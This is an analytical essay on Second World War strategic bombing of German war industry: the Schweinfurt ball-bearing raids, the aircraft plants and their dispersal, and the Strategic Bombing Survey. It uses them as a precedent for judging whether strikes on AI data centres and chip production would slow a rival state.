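# Strategic bombing of war industry as a precedent for striking AI compute

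## Attacking a war economy and why AI compute is compared with it

Strategic bombing is air attack on the economy and population that sustain a war, rather than on the armies, ships and aircraft that fight it. In the Second World War, Britain and the United States bombed Germany's factories, fuel plants, railways and cities, and the United States later bombed Japan in much the same way. Both campaigns aimed at the enemy's war potential, meaning the industry, fuel, transport and other resources a state uses to build and sustain its armed forces. In November 1944, the American government set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (the Survey) to find out what the bombing had achieved.

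The Survey's findings are now relevant to attacks on AI compute, which consists of large numbers of specialised chips in large buildings. Data centres came under attack in 2026, and some policy analysts want states to threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects. The best-known version of this proposal is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Whether such a strike would work depends partly on features specific to computing. But as with earlier attacks on industry, much depends on how long the damage lasts and when it begins to affect the other side's forces.

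### The delay between the factory and the front

Sinking a submarine weakens a navy that day. Wrecking the yard that builds submarines weakens it only later, when a lost boat has no replacement. The Enemy Objectives Unit, a small group of mostly American economists in London who advised the US bomber forces, put numbers on this delay in the spring of 1943. One of its members, Rostow, in *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*, sets out the reasoning. A country's strength in any weapon is a pool. Production and repair fill it, and losses drain it. If production stops altogether and losses carry on as before, the pool lasts for

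T = S / W

months, where S is the number of weapons in front-line service and W is the number lost each month. The unit's estimates for Germany looked like this:

| Weapon | Front-line strength | Monthly production | Monthly losses | Months to use up the force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2,000 | 650 | 650 | 3 |
| Bombers | 2,400 | 550 | 550 | 4 |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Submarines | 300 | 22 | 6 | 50 |
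| Army trucks | 400,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 50 |

Rostow claims only order-of-magnitude accuracy for such figures. The formula also overstates the effect of bombing, because a commander who knows that no replacements are coming can fight less and make his force last.

On these numbers, ending fighter production would halve the German fighter force in about a month and a half, and ending tank production would halve the tank force in five months. But the planners had ball bearings in mind as the target, and German industry held several months' supply in stock and in goods still being made. Allowing for that supply, the unit estimated the delay at five months for fighters and nine for tanks, on assumptions it called optimistic. By subtraction, bearings already made accounted for roughly three and a half to four months of each delay.

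The unit concluded that bombers should attack the production of weapons that are lost and replaced quickly, such as aircraft, and that for durable weapons the Allies would do better to increase the enemy's losses. Allied leaders had done the opposite at Casablanca in January 1943 by putting submarine yards first on the target list. In its summary report on the European war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) judged that the raids on submarine bases and yards accomplished little. Bombs could not penetrate the twelve-foot concrete roofs of the submarine pens, and the attack on the yards was too light to be more than troublesome. Warships and radar-equipped patrol aircraft beat the submarines at sea in the spring of 1943, and in June the planners moved the German aircraft industry to the top of the list.

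### The industrial web

American airmen chose industry as their target long before anyone worked out delays of this sort. In late 1917 Major Edgar Gorrell of the US Army Air Service, borrowing heavily from a British officer, Lord Tiverton, drew up a plan to break the deadlock in France by bombing the commercial centres and supply lines behind the German armies. *Air Force Strategic Bombing and Its Counterpoints from World War I to Vietnam* (Trimble, 2018) traces the idea from Gorrell to the Air Corps Tactical School, where the army's air arm taught its future commanders. In the 1930s instructors there developed what became known as the industrial web theory. They taught that the industries of a modern economy depend on one another, so accurate bombing of a few key points would bring down the rest and destroy the enemy's ability and will to fight.

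One of those instructors, Muir Fairchild, had surveyed American industry in about 1932 to find the points most exposed to air attack, according to the *History of the Organization and Operations of the Committee of Operations Analysts* (1944). He later lectured on the national economic structure, using the New York industrial area as an example. *Vital and Vulnerable*, a chapter on those lectures, describes his argument that hitting a relatively small number of economic nodes would paralyse a country, and that bombing civilians directly was both unethical and less effective.

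The theory rested on little evidence. The people who devised it had studied the United States, which nobody had bombed, and applied their conclusions to countries whose factories they had never seen. They also assumed that destroying much of a country's production would make it stop fighting, though a country may fight on despite such losses. Trimble points out that the theory was useful to the Air Corps, which was short of money and wanted independence. A promise of decisive victory without the slaughter of the trenches helped its case for both. Kenneth Walker, another instructor, taught that a well-flown bomber attack would be "an offensive that cannot be stopped". In 1941 several of the school's instructors moved to Washington and wrote the theory into the air force's basic war plan.

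### How the planners chose targets

Planners who believed in key nodes still had to identify them. In December 1942 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, ordered a study of how fast bombing would wear down the German war effort and by what date it would make an invasion possible. The Committee of Operations Analysts, which carried out the study, included air officers and civilians such as the lawyer Elihu Root Jr., the banker Thomas Lamont and the historian Edward Earle. *The CBO Plan*, part of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, calls it strange that nobody on the committee specialised in industrial engineering or management.

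The committee reported on 8 March 1943, with studies of nineteen German industries finished or nearly so. It declined to name a date for the invasion, because it could not foresee the size of the bomber force and had too little combat experience to judge accuracy or losses. It did advise heavy destruction in a few essential industries over light damage in many, and it estimated that destroying some sixty targets, and keeping them out of action, "would gravely impair and might paralyze" the enemy's war effort. The bombing plan that followed, *CBO Trident*, took up six of the committee's target systems with 76 targets. (A target system is a set of plants or services that an attacker hits together because the enemy needs what they jointly supply.)

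The Enemy Objectives Unit in London had started by studying single factories. Its analysts visited British plants that used the same processes as the German ones, asked the managers what would hurt most, and eventually wrote 285 reports on where to aim. They then developed general principles. Rostow recalls in *Waging Economic Warfare From London* that they looked for the smallest number of targets whose loss would have the greatest, fastest and longest-lasting effect on the battlefield. They did not count on a collapse of morale, arguing that Germany had given up in 1918 because its commanders saw that they were beaten in the field. In effect, the unit kept only the half of the industrial web theory that concerned production, leaving out willpower.

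The methods of the two groups overlap heavily, and between them they yield five tests of a target besides the delay already described.

A product is indispensable if the enemy's forces would fight worse without it. Current consumption is a poor guide to how much is indispensable. Air force analysts asked American railway experts how much capacity the United States could lose and still supply its armies. The experts replied that the railways were already strained and any cut would be serious, but on further study the analysts estimated that the country could lose almost a third without harming the war effort. They put the threshold for Germany at 31 per cent. An industry can also be indispensable but too far back in the chain of production to be worth hitting. Every tank needs steel, but a government that loses steel mills can restart idle ones, cut civilian consumption and use metal already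 processed, all before the army runs short of tanks.

Concentration is the share of output that comes from a small number of plants, and what counts as small depends on how many the attacker can bomb. In February 1944 the Enemy Objectives Unit counted 54 sites, 23 synthetic-fuel plants and 31 refineries, that produced more than 90 per cent of the Axis supply of refined and synthetic oil. Until then, a system of 50 to 60 targets had seemed beyond the air force's strength.

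The cushion consists of the stocks, spare capacity and substitutes that let an economy lose output without affecting its armed forces. It is probably the hardest of the five to see from outside. The committee relied on American industry as a model for German industry, which the official historians judge unsound. After the war, the Survey concluded that Germany had been under-mobilised for most of the conflict. Much of its industry worked a single shift, relatively few women worked in factories, and machinery was plentiful and partly idle, so managers could replace what the bombs destroyed.

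A plant's vulnerability depends on whether the attacker can hit it and whether a hit breaks the part that matters. The Enemy Objectives Unit wrote about individual buildings, but the bombers flew in formation and dropped their bombs in a pattern, and few plants were larger than the pattern. The Survey found that only about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precision targets over the whole war fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The figure reached 70 per cent in the best month, February 1945.

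Recovery time is how long a damaged plant or industry takes to return to its earlier output. Unless it is very long, the attacker has to hit the target again before the repairs are complete (re-attack), which is why the committee wrote of "continued neutralization" as well as destruction. The enemy can meanwhile make re-attack harder by dispersal, splitting production among many small, hidden or underground sites.

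These tests do not always favour the same target. In 1943 the planners argued over whether to bomb German fighter assembly plants or the plants that built the fighters' engines. They thought an assembly plant might be working again within a month, while an engine plant would take six months or more. But engine plants were harder to damage, and even after a perfect raid on them, Germany would have enough engines in stock to finish more than 500 fighters in the month to six weeks before the shortage reached the assembly lines. With an invasion to prepare, the committee preferred a quick effect to a lasting one and gave assembly plants priority. Another planner with the same figures and more time could reasonably have chosen the engine plants.

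### What the Survey was

All of these were wartime estimates, made from photographs, prisoners' statements and economic guesswork. The Survey's great advantage was access to the enemy's own records. The Secretary of War established it on 3 November 1944 at President Roosevelt's direction. Franklin D'Olier was its chairman, and its directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, the social psychologist Rensis Likert, and George Ball and Paul Nitze, who both later became senior officials in Washington. It had posts for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men.

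The Survey's teams followed close behind the advancing armies because records disappeared quickly, and four of its people were killed. The teams inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas and questioned thousands of Germans, including nearly all the surviving political and military leaders. They found government documents in barns, caves, a hen house and coffins. This work produced about two hundred detailed reports. ibiblio's *United States Strategic Bombing Survey Reports* lists reports on subjects ranging from the whole German war economy to a single locomotive roundhouse in Ulm. In September 1945 D'Olier and the directors moved to Tokyo to do the same for Japan.

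The Survey had no access to targets in territory held by Soviet forces, so its evidence is thinnest for the east. Its study of German morale covered only the west and south of the country. The Survey acknowledged that it often could not separate one cause from another in the last months of the war, because fuel, transport and cities were all under attack at once while Allied armies advanced from both sides. Production records are better evidence than the opinions of men such as Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who were interrogated as prisoners and had reasons to flatter their captors or shift blame. The Survey also warned readers against assuming that what had worked in Europe would work in other circumstances.

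The Survey's sponsors also had an interest in its conclusions. According to the Truman Library's *Records of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey*, the reports were meant to provide a basis for judging the importance of air power and for planning the future armed forces. The Army Air Forces were still part of the army and wanted to leave it, so a verdict that bombing had been decisive would have greatly helped their case. The Survey is still useful, but its findings that American precision raids failed deserve more trust than its findings that they succeeded, because the failures ran against its sponsors' interest. Its low opinion of the British raids on cities also deserves less trust, since those were the rival method.

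### What AI compute is

AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, and the data centres that house and power them. Most of the chips are graphics processors or similar processors, built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Engineers connect thousands of them into a cluster that works on a single problem. A cluster also needs a fast internal network, cooling and a great deal of electricity, and it stops if any of these fails.

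Training is the very large computation that produces a model. A cluster adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, over weeks or months until the model does its task well. Developers save the weights at intervals, so if training is interrupted, they lose only the work done since the last save, provided they have another cluster on which to resume. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. A single request takes far less computing than training does, and any data centre with suitable chips and a copy of the weights can handle it. Unlike a ball-bearing factory, the weights are a file that a developer can copy and store in several countries.

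Data centres depend on chip factories, which cost billions of dollars, take years to build, and need machines that very few companies can make. One firm in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. This production is more concentrated than the industries that bombing planners targeted in 1943, but the factory a rival depends on may be in a third country and supply the attacker too. Destroying a factory would cut the supply of new chips but leave installed ones running, while destroying a data centre would remove computing capacity at once.

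AI compute resembles the industrial web in that a few expensive sites appear to support everything else. Whether the comparison holds depends on two questions. The first is whether striking compute would slow a rival, and by how much once the rival has used its spare capacity and made repairs. The second is whether it would leave the rival unable to retaliate. A strike could slow a rival without disarming it, because a state that loses its data centres overnight still has its missiles, aircraft and submarines. Its leaders can order a reply within hours, while the delays in the 1943 table run to months and years. The gap would narrow if those forces already relied on inference to find targets or steer drones, because compute used that way is closer to a weapon in service than to a factory.

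## Ball bearings at Schweinfurt, 1943–1944

A ball bearing is a ring of hard steel balls that lets a shaft turn with very little friction. Aircraft engines, tanks, trucks and the machine tools that shape their parts all need them, and German aircraft makers alone used 2.4 million a month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (2010). Much of the industry had grown up in the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt, where the mechanic Friedrich Fischer had invented a machine in 1883 that made mass production possible. The Survey estimated that plants in and around the town made about half of Germany's bearings, while *The Cost of Schweinfurt* puts the share at nearly two-thirds.

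Bearings therefore did very well on two of the planners' tests, indispensability and concentration. American planners expected the loss of bearings to have a cascading effect on Germany's ability to fight, as The National WWII Museum's *“Black Thursday” October 14, 1943* explains. Before the second raid, officers told the bomber crews that success might shorten the war by six months, according to a contemporary press report reproduced in *Mission 8*.

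The plan's weak point was Germany's reserve of bearings. The Enemy Objectives Unit had estimated it at three and a half to four months' supply, so stopping production for a few weeks would achieve nothing at the front. According to *Execution and Evaluation*, a chapter of an American air planner's memoir, the bombing plan called for an attack on Schweinfurt as soon as 300 bombers were available. Commanders did not want to wait for long-range escort fighters, because the Germans might notice in the meantime how exposed the factories were and disperse them.

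British bombers did not attack Schweinfurt in 1943. Arthur Harris, the head of RAF Bomber Command, was bombing cities by night and dismissed bearings and other bottlenecks as "panacea targets", meaning supposed cure-alls. He also said his crews could not find such a small town in the dark. The Air Ministry wanted him to attack it anyway but could not persuade him that year.

### The two raids

The US Eighth Air Force, based in England, first raided Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey counted 200 attacking B-17 four-engined bombers and 36 losses. Another force bombed the Messerschmitt fighter works at Regensburg the same day, and later accounts divide the day's 60 losses differently. The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, assigns 24 to Schweinfurt and 36 to Regensburg. World History Encyclopedia's *The Schweinfurt-Regensburg Raids*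 reports 230 bombers sent to Schweinfurt, with 36 lost there and 24 at Regensburg. The Survey also gives 36 for Schweinfurt, so the official history probably has the figures reversed.

Plant records show 80 high-explosive hits on the two main bearing works. At Kugelfischer, the raid destroyed or damaged 663 machines. The ball-making department was worst affected, and its output fell from 140 tons in July to 69 in August and 50 in September. The Survey found that Schweinfurt's bearing production fell by almost exactly the same proportion, to 35 per cent of the pre-raid level in September.

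Other sources give a much smaller drop. Maxwell Air Force Base's *‘Black Thursday’* puts it at 34 per cent, Speer's memoirs at 38 per cent and the National WWII Museum at 40 per cent. These figures may be for Germany as a whole. If Schweinfurt made half the country's bearings and lost 65 per cent of its output, national output fell by about a third.

The Eighth Air Force needed two months before it could return to Schweinfurt. In early September it sent a large force against aircraft and bearing factories around Stuttgart, but cloud hid them. The force attacked whatever other targets it could find and lost 45 bombers. Meanwhile, the Germans strengthened their defences. Fairchild Air Force Base estimates that the bombers faced over 800 fighters on the second Schweinfurt raid, compared with 300 on the first.

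On 14 October, by the Survey's count, 228 bombers took part. The Americans lost 62, and another 138 came back damaged, some beyond repair. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 60 shot down out of 291. The totals probably differ because the magazine's includes every bomber that reached the Dutch coast, while the Survey's includes only those that reached the target. The bombing was more accurate this time. Speer believed the raid destroyed 67 per cent of Schweinfurt's capacity, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Back to Schweinfurt* (2018) puts the figure at 75 per cent. The official historians rank the raid as the most damaging of the war on the bearing industry.

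A bomber crew's tour of duty was 25 missions, and if one bomber in five was lost on every mission, fewer than one crew in 250 would complete it. After the October 1943 raid, the Eighth Air Force stopped sending bombers beyond the range of their fighter escort, which put Schweinfurt out of reach until February 1944.

### How the industry recovered

The German government appointed a commissioner for bearings with unlimited priority to requisition men and materials. Photographs of the ruins made the losses look worse than they were, because machines and machine tools had suffered far less than the buildings around them. The Survey found the same pattern at most of the bombed plants it inspected. Part of the reason was the size of the bombs. Fewer than a third of those dropped in August weighed 1,000 pounds, and Haywood Hansell, then a senior planner with the Eighth Air Force, thought the lighter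 ones had done little to the targets. Even so, hundreds of machines needed repair or replacement, and according to the official history, output began to recover in November.

Meanwhile, the factories that used bearings drew on their stocks. Accounts differ on how large these were. In his memoirs, Speer put them at six to eight weeks' supply and described factories sending men to Schweinfurt with knapsacks to collect each day's output. The Survey called the stocks substantial. The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, went further, concluding that stocks were so large, and the aircraft industry's supply lines so full, that even the most successful bombing of bearing plants could not have cut aircraft production appreciably. Speer's account may be compatible with the other two if he was counting only the central reserve and not the bearings that aircraft and tank makers already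 had.

German engineers reduced demand for scarce bearings by redesigning equipment, where they could, to use simpler types or types in good supply. Buyers sought more finished bearings from Sweden and Switzerland, neutral countries whose factories American bombers could not attack. Imports already mattered before the raids, if the figures on the popular history site Weapons and Warfare are right. The site puts Schweinfurt's share at 52 per cent of German production but only 39 per cent of the bearings Germany obtained from all sources, which implies that about a quarter of the supply came from outside German production.

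Dispersal took longer, because after the August raid Speer could not let production stop while the machines were in transit. After the October raid, he decided to disperse the factories. By February 1944 one of the main firms, Vereinigte Kugellager Fabriken, had moved 549 machines to new sites and kept 73 per cent of its stock in Schweinfurt. The official historians estimate that the town's value as a target was then about 60 per cent of what it had been in October.

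On 24 February, 238 B-17s attacked Schweinfurt, and that night the RAF, guided by the fires, dropped a much greater weight of bombs on the town. It was the heaviest combined attack on Schweinfurt yet, but it did less harm to the industry than the October raid. Three of the four bearing plants suffered major damage, especially in the departments that made the rings. But half of the ball-making department had already been moved elsewhere, and the attack destroyed only another 10 per cent of its machines.

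Further raids eventually brought the total weight of bombs aimed at the industry to about 12,000 tons, roughly 0.5 per cent of all the tonnage dropped in the air war. By the autumn of 1944, production was back to its pre-raid level.

The bearing industry took about a year to recover, roughly as long as the planners had expected. But they had underestimated how long German industry could manage on reduced supplies.

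### Speer's four months

The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production". Galbraith, one of its directors, later called them "sadly useless" in an article for Outlook India. Speer likewise wrote that the lack of bearings had not prevented the production of a single tank or aircraft. But he thought the Allies had thrown away a victory. When asked after the war, he said that continuous attacks on the industry would have critically weakened armaments production after two months and brought it to a standstill after four.

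Some simple arithmetic helps to test this. If industry holds a stock equal to M months of normal use, and the supply falls by a fraction f, the stock lasts

M / f

months. After the August raid, f was about one-third. On Speer's own figure of six to eight weeks' stock, bearings would have run out four to six months later, between late December 1943 and early February 1944. On the Allied estimate of three and a half to four months, they would have lasted eleven or twelve months, which is about as long as the recovery took. The October raid would have brought these dates forward, and imports and redesign would have pushed them back. Since no general shortage followed, either the stocks were larger than Speer remembered or the substitutes made a big difference.

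If production had stopped everywhere, f would have been 1, and the stocks would have run out in between six weeks and four months. Speer's forecast fits that range, so it is a reasonable estimate of the effect of a complete and lasting stoppage, but the raids came nowhere near causing one. Around half of German output came from outside Schweinfurt, including 10 to 15 per cent from a plant at Steyr in Austria and more from Stuttgart and from Erkner, near Berlin. Speer spoke of five or six small targets. The Eighth Air Force would have needed several times the bombers it had in 1943, or far lower losses, to shut them all down within weeks of each other and keep them shut.

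Speer is also a doubtful witness on this point. His story suited the Americans because it made their choice of target look brilliant and blamed the failure on what he called "pointless area bombing", which was mainly British. It also suited him by making his ministry's recovery look like a narrow escape. His memory of factories fetching bearings in knapsacks suggests real anxiety in late 1943, but by his own account the shortage never reduced Germany's weapons output.

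The Survey's finding also needs some qualification. Air raids on aircraft factories, dispersal and bad weather were holding down fighter deliveries in late 1943, so a small further loss from a shortage of bearings would be hard to detect in the totals. According to one German answer to Allied questions from 1945, reproduced in EUCMH's *The Effects of Allied Bombing of Germany* (2022), shortages of bearings and fuel held up the development of jet aircraft. The official history argues that reorganising German industry in response to the raids of 1943 reduced production as much as the early bombing itself did, although it left the factories better placed to survive later attacks. These effects were much smaller than the planners had promised.

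### Whether the theory failed

Harris could claim that events had proved him right, since the Allies took heavy losses attacking a supposed bottleneck and Germany found ways around it. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, his objection rested on a general distrust of bottleneck targets and a claim about what his crews could find at night. It did not address bearing stocks or Swedish imports, so it did not show why he would be right about Schweinfurt.

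His claim about navigation was even weaker. In February 1944 the British bombed the town by the light of fires that American bombers had started. The October raid had also started fires, so the British might have been able to do the same four months earlier. By staying away, Harris helped bring about the failure he had predicted. His own method did no better by this measure, since the Survey found that city raids before the autumn of 1944 did not substantially affect German war production.

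John Correll's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* defends the theory and blames the execution. It argues that two raids had a dramatic effect on bearing production and that a sustained effort would have devastated German industry. The Survey partly supports this view, noting that the Allies did not promptly re-attack the bearing plants as they later did the oil plants. The official historians blame the choice of target, because Germany had too large a cushion for any bombing of bearing plants to matter much.

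The official historians have the stronger case for the campaign that the Allies could actually have fought. The industrial web theorists were right that bearings were indispensable and that a few plants made most of them, but wrong to expect that the enemy would feel their loss quickly. A complete stoppage lasting half a year might well have crippled German arms production, as Correll believes, and the results of two raids can't rule that out. But the failure to keep attacking reflected a flaw in the plan itself, because American planners had assumed that bombers could fight their way to distant targets without an escort.

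Waiting would not have solved the problem either. The commanders attacked early because they feared that the Germans would disperse the factories, but the early attacks were too weak to destroy the factories and gave the Germans a reason to disperse them. By February 1944, when the Eighth Air Force could reach Schweinfurt with bearable losses, one of the main firms had already moved more than a quarter of its machines elsewhere.

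## Aircraft factories and their dispersal, 1943–1944

The Allies ranked the German aircraft industry above ball bearings as a target because they wanted to defeat the Luftwaffe, the German air force, before invading France in 1944.

Aircraft plants were a harder target than the bearing works at Schweinfurt. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) describes an industry laid out with bombing in mind. The new factories of the 1930s stood in open country. The Air Ministry limited most buildings to about 75,000 square feet, so a typical plant had several buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres. More than one firm made each of the main fighters. The industry also had at least twice the capacity it was using, because most plants worked a single shift until 1944. In theory, if bombers destroyed half of the industry, the other half could build as many aircraft as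 before by adding a second shift.

This reserve came more from low demand than from foresight. In 1941 or 1942 Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft procurement, protested that 360 fighters a month would be far too few against Britain and America. The chief of the air staff replied that he would not know what to do with more. The Air Ministry did not issue programmes for a steep rise in output until August and October 1943. The October programme set a target of 3,327 single-engine fighters for July 1944, more than three times the output of July 1943. Germany had therefore ordered the 1944 increase before the heaviest raids began.

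### The setback of 1943

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey counted 5,092 tons of bombs dropped on 14 plants in the attacks of 1943. Most were airframe plants, which built the wings and body and assembled the finished aircraft. Combined monthly acceptances of two fighters, meaning aircraft that inspectors had passed as ready for delivery, then fell by nearly half between July and December. Acceptances of the Messerschmitt Me 109, the standard single-engine fighter, fell from 725 in July to 536 in September and 357 in December. Acceptances of the Focke-Wulf Fw 190 fell from 325 in July to 203 in December.

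The Survey names dispersal and poor weather as causes alongside bomb damage, but gives no figure for either. The aircraft report's monthly figures for American bombing, which add up to the same 5,092 tons for April to December, fall from 1,243 tons in July to 756 in October and 238 in December. Acceptances were therefore lowest when American bombing was lightest. Earlier damage may have taken time to show, and these figures leave out British raids. But the pattern fits the Survey's finding that the summer raids led firms to disperse their plants more vigorously, and that they lost output while they moved.

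Bad weather probably explains much of the December low. Inspectors could not accept an aircraft until it had flown, so finished fighters waited on the ground for better conditions, and the Survey thought some of them were likely counted in later months. In January 1944 acceptances of single-engine fighters jumped to 1,315, more than double December's total for the two main types, a larger increase than factories recovering from air raids could have achieved in a month through production alone.

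The setback looks even smaller over a longer period. Single-engine fighter production averaged 753 a month in the first half of 1943 and 851 in the second. The raids did slow Germany's growth in production, since January's figure, even with the backlog from December, was about a fifth below the 1,679 scheduled in the October programme.

### February 1944 and the Fighter Staff

The P-51 Mustang, a fighter that could escort bombers deep into Germany, became available in December 1943. The older P-47 had also gained range. In the last week of February 1944, often called Big Week, American bombers dropped 3,636 tons on German aircraft plants, equal to over 70 per cent of the tonnage for all of 1943. They hit 23 airframe plants and three engine plants in six days. Over that week and the following weeks, the Allies hit every aircraft plant they knew of in Germany. Karl-Otto Saur, who took charge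 of fighter production at about this time, said that by 1 March the raids had damaged three-quarters of the airframe factories. The worst hit had lost 75 per cent of their buildings and 30 per cent of their machines and tooling.

Acceptances were nevertheless higher in March than in January. Monthly output more than doubled between February and July, and the total for 1944 was 39,807 aircraft of all types, up from 25,527 in 1943. Germany was building more small fighters and fewer large bombers, so aircraft counts overstate the growth in production, but output measured by airframe weight still rose 98 per cent from February to July.

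Allied intelligence missed the recovery, estimating single-engine fighter production in the first half of 1944 at 655 a month when the real average was 1,581. Analysts judged damage to airframe buildings well from photographs. But the Survey's inspectors later rated more than 60 per cent of the analysts' estimates of damage to the equipment inside as poor, because machine tools had survived, as they had at Schweinfurt.

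German leaders gave much of the credit to the Fighter Staff (Jägerstab), an emergency body formed in late February. Until then the Air Ministry had run aircraft production separately from Speer's armaments ministry and competed with it for materials. Milch asked Speer for a joint organisation and became its first chief. Saur, a Speer official whom Hitler favoured, replaced him within days.

Saur imposed a 72-hour week, with no Sundays off when a plant was behind schedule. A second shift made up for most of the capacity that bombs had destroyed. Workers on the long week got extra meat, cognac and cigarettes. Teams stood by in Berlin, ready to leave at once for any bombed plant, and couriers carried scarce parts. Managers who missed their targets risked arrest, and Saur's staff threatened some with the concentration camp at Dachau. By October 1944 nearly half the airframe workers were foreigners,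 prisoners of war or Jews, and Germany had coerced many of the foreigners into coming.

Saur also claimed to have cut the number of aircraft types from 45 to nine. The Survey's summary report lists the reduction in types among the reasons for the recovery, but the aircraft report found that the production records did not support his claim. The Me 109, the Fw 190 and the Junkers Ju 88 family already made up 74 per cent of the year's output, and the number of versions of the two fighters roughly doubled during 1944. Cancelling bombers released labour, but the 20,000 workers transferred to fighter plants moved in August, after total output had peaked.

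The state of the production line in February explains more of the March surge, because an aircraft takes months to get from order to delivery and no new office could have created the surge from nothing. Manufacturers had ordered the materials under the programmes of August and October 1943. The autumn raids then hit mainly final assembly, so parts and half-finished aircraft piled up awaiting assembly, and the Fighter Staff pushed this backlog through. The aircraft report concludes that in March Saur achieved the growth rate that the October programme had scheduled to start in January. He also moved effort from the early stages of production to the late ones, which raised deliveries in the spring but could not go on for long.

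By this account, the autumn and February raids together delayed German fighter production by about two months. The delay had some value because it came in the months before the invasion, but the Allies had hoped for far more.

### Three hundred small factories

Dispersal was meant to protect output after the backlog ran out. The Air Ministry had completed a plan for the whole industry in 1942, but the general order came only in February 1944 because manufacturers objected to the cost and the high command disliked such a defensive measure. Saur planned to spread 27 main airframe plants over 729 small ones, and the industry had reached about 300 when the war ended. Engine makers went from 51 plants to 249 between April and August 1944.

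Firms had to find their own premises, such as textile mills, which they ran as branches with their existing workers. Before a move, they usually worked extra shifts to build up a stock of parts. German tooling made moving easier. Workers assemble a wing or fuselage in a jig, a rigid frame that holds the pieces in exactly the right position. German jigs were mostly bolted steel frames that crews could take down and put up elsewhere. Each plant checked its jigs against a master copy, so a wing made in one town would fit a fuselage made in another.

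The cheapest sites were among the best. At Horgau, near Augsburg, Messerschmitt built wings and other parts of the Me 262 jet fighter in 21 wooden buildings under the trees beside a motorway. Allied photographic interpreters noticed aircraft using the road as a runway, and fighters destroyed many of them there, but nobody found the forest factories. Messerschmitt later compared one of these, at Gauting, with an underground plant at Kematen:

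| | Gauting (forest) | Kematen (underground) |
|---|---|---|
| Productive floor space | 60,000 sq ft | 27,000 sq ft |
| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Cost in marks | 700,000 | 4,076,000 |
| Working time lost to raids | 50 hours a month | None |

Many firms moved underground anyway, although rocket and flying-bomb production had priority for the tunnels. Daimler-Benz moved engine production into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, where damp damaged the machine tools and a rockfall killed workers. Its managers concluded that an underground plant was hopeless unless it had its own power, water, foundry and assembly line.

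Dispersal required more labour and equipment even where it went well. Karl Frydag, who headed the industry's main committee, estimated that it took 20 per cent more workers, because somebody had to move, inspect and keep track of parts at every site. It also spread experienced managers too thinly. Each new branch needed its own jigs, and the shortage of toolmakers helps explain why output fell behind schedule in the second half of 1944.

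The loss of quality was smaller than German pilots believed. Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, complained that landing-gear wheels from different makers did not always match, and pilots called their machines "backyard" airplanes. The aircraft report found no conclusive evidence that poor workmanship had cut performance by more than 5 to 10 per cent, and it judged that better designs had made up for the loss. The shortage of spare parts may have been more serious. Saur set aside as few spares as he could, because using the parts in new aircraft raised his production figures. Those figures did not account for damaged fighters that squadrons could not repair for lack of spares.

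The biggest drawback of dispersal was its dependence on transport. A firm that had moved a wing across a factory yard now sent it by rail, sometimes for hundreds of miles. The small sites were almost impossible for bombers to find but useless without the railways, which the Allies attacked heavily later in 1944. Output per worker fell substantially after July as deliveries broke down. Germany then tried to reunite production in large underground plants and concrete bunkers with roofs 20 to 30 feet thick, but had not finished any of the bunkers when the war ended.

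The aircraft report estimates that bombing kept Germany from building about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944. It attributes about half of this shortfall to damaged plants and half to dispersal, but argues that it would have been at least as large without dispersal. The estimate is the gap between planned and actual production, so it depends on the plans being realistic. The report calls the plans from July 1944 onwards "fantasy" programmes, so 18,000 looks too high. The October 1943 programme is a better yardstick, and against it Germany was 700 single-engine fighters short in July 1944, or about a fifth of the target.

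### Whether engines were the better target

The planners preferred a quick effect to a lasting one, so the Eighth Air Force aimed about 60 per cent of its aircraft-industry bomb tonnage at airframe plants and 20 per cent at engine plants. After the war, Göring and Speer told interrogators that the Allies should have attacked the engine plants first.

Engines were a tighter limit on aircraft production than airframes. Workers could assemble an airframe in almost any large shed, but an engine needed precision machining and a run on a test stand, and a damaged stand could take months to repair. Engine makers also had less spare capacity, at least for some models, and took longer to start making a new product. The BMW 801, which powered the Fw 190, was often in critically short supply. BMW's Munich plant lost about 400 engines, or a month's production, to a raid in March 1943. In the summer of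 1944 BMW moved the work to a railway tunnel in Alsace, then had to bring it back almost immediately as the Allied armies approached. The two moves reduced output by several thousand engines, more than the earlier bombing had.

The same limit delayed the Me 262, which was much faster than any Allied fighter. Its engine was not ready for series production until June 1944, and the airframe makers did not receive large numbers of engines until October. Germans interrogated after the war blamed the delay on Hitler's order to convert the aircraft to a fighter-bomber, but that order can explain only part of it.

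The Allies may not have been able to close the engine plants in 1943. Many plants were in reinforced concrete buildings with several floors, and a 500-pound bomb, the usual size, rarely did much damage below the top two. By September 1944 bombing had destroyed only about 5 per cent of the industry's machine tools. Dr Werner, the head of the engine committee, agreed that destroying the engine plants would have stopped aircraft production more surely, but he doubted that the Allies had enough heavy bombs or could have hit the plants with them. Engines did not become critically short until the second half of 1944, partly because Germany had switched from twin-engine bombers to fighters that needed only one.

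The aircraft report says that engine plants should have received more attention earlier in the campaign, but it also defends attacking airframe plants as a way to weaken the Luftwaffe by June 1944. Both judgements seem right, given that deadline.

### More fighters, fewer pilots

By the spring of 1944, German factories were delivering more fighters than ever, but the Luftwaffe had ceased to offer effective opposition, mainly because of the American escort fighters. Their first duty had been to protect the bombers, but in early 1944 they received orders to draw German fighters into battle and engage them at every opportunity. The Luftwaffe could decline battle only by leaving its aircraft factories undefended. The Survey puts claimed German fighter losses at 1,115 in January, 1,118 in February and 1,217 in March.

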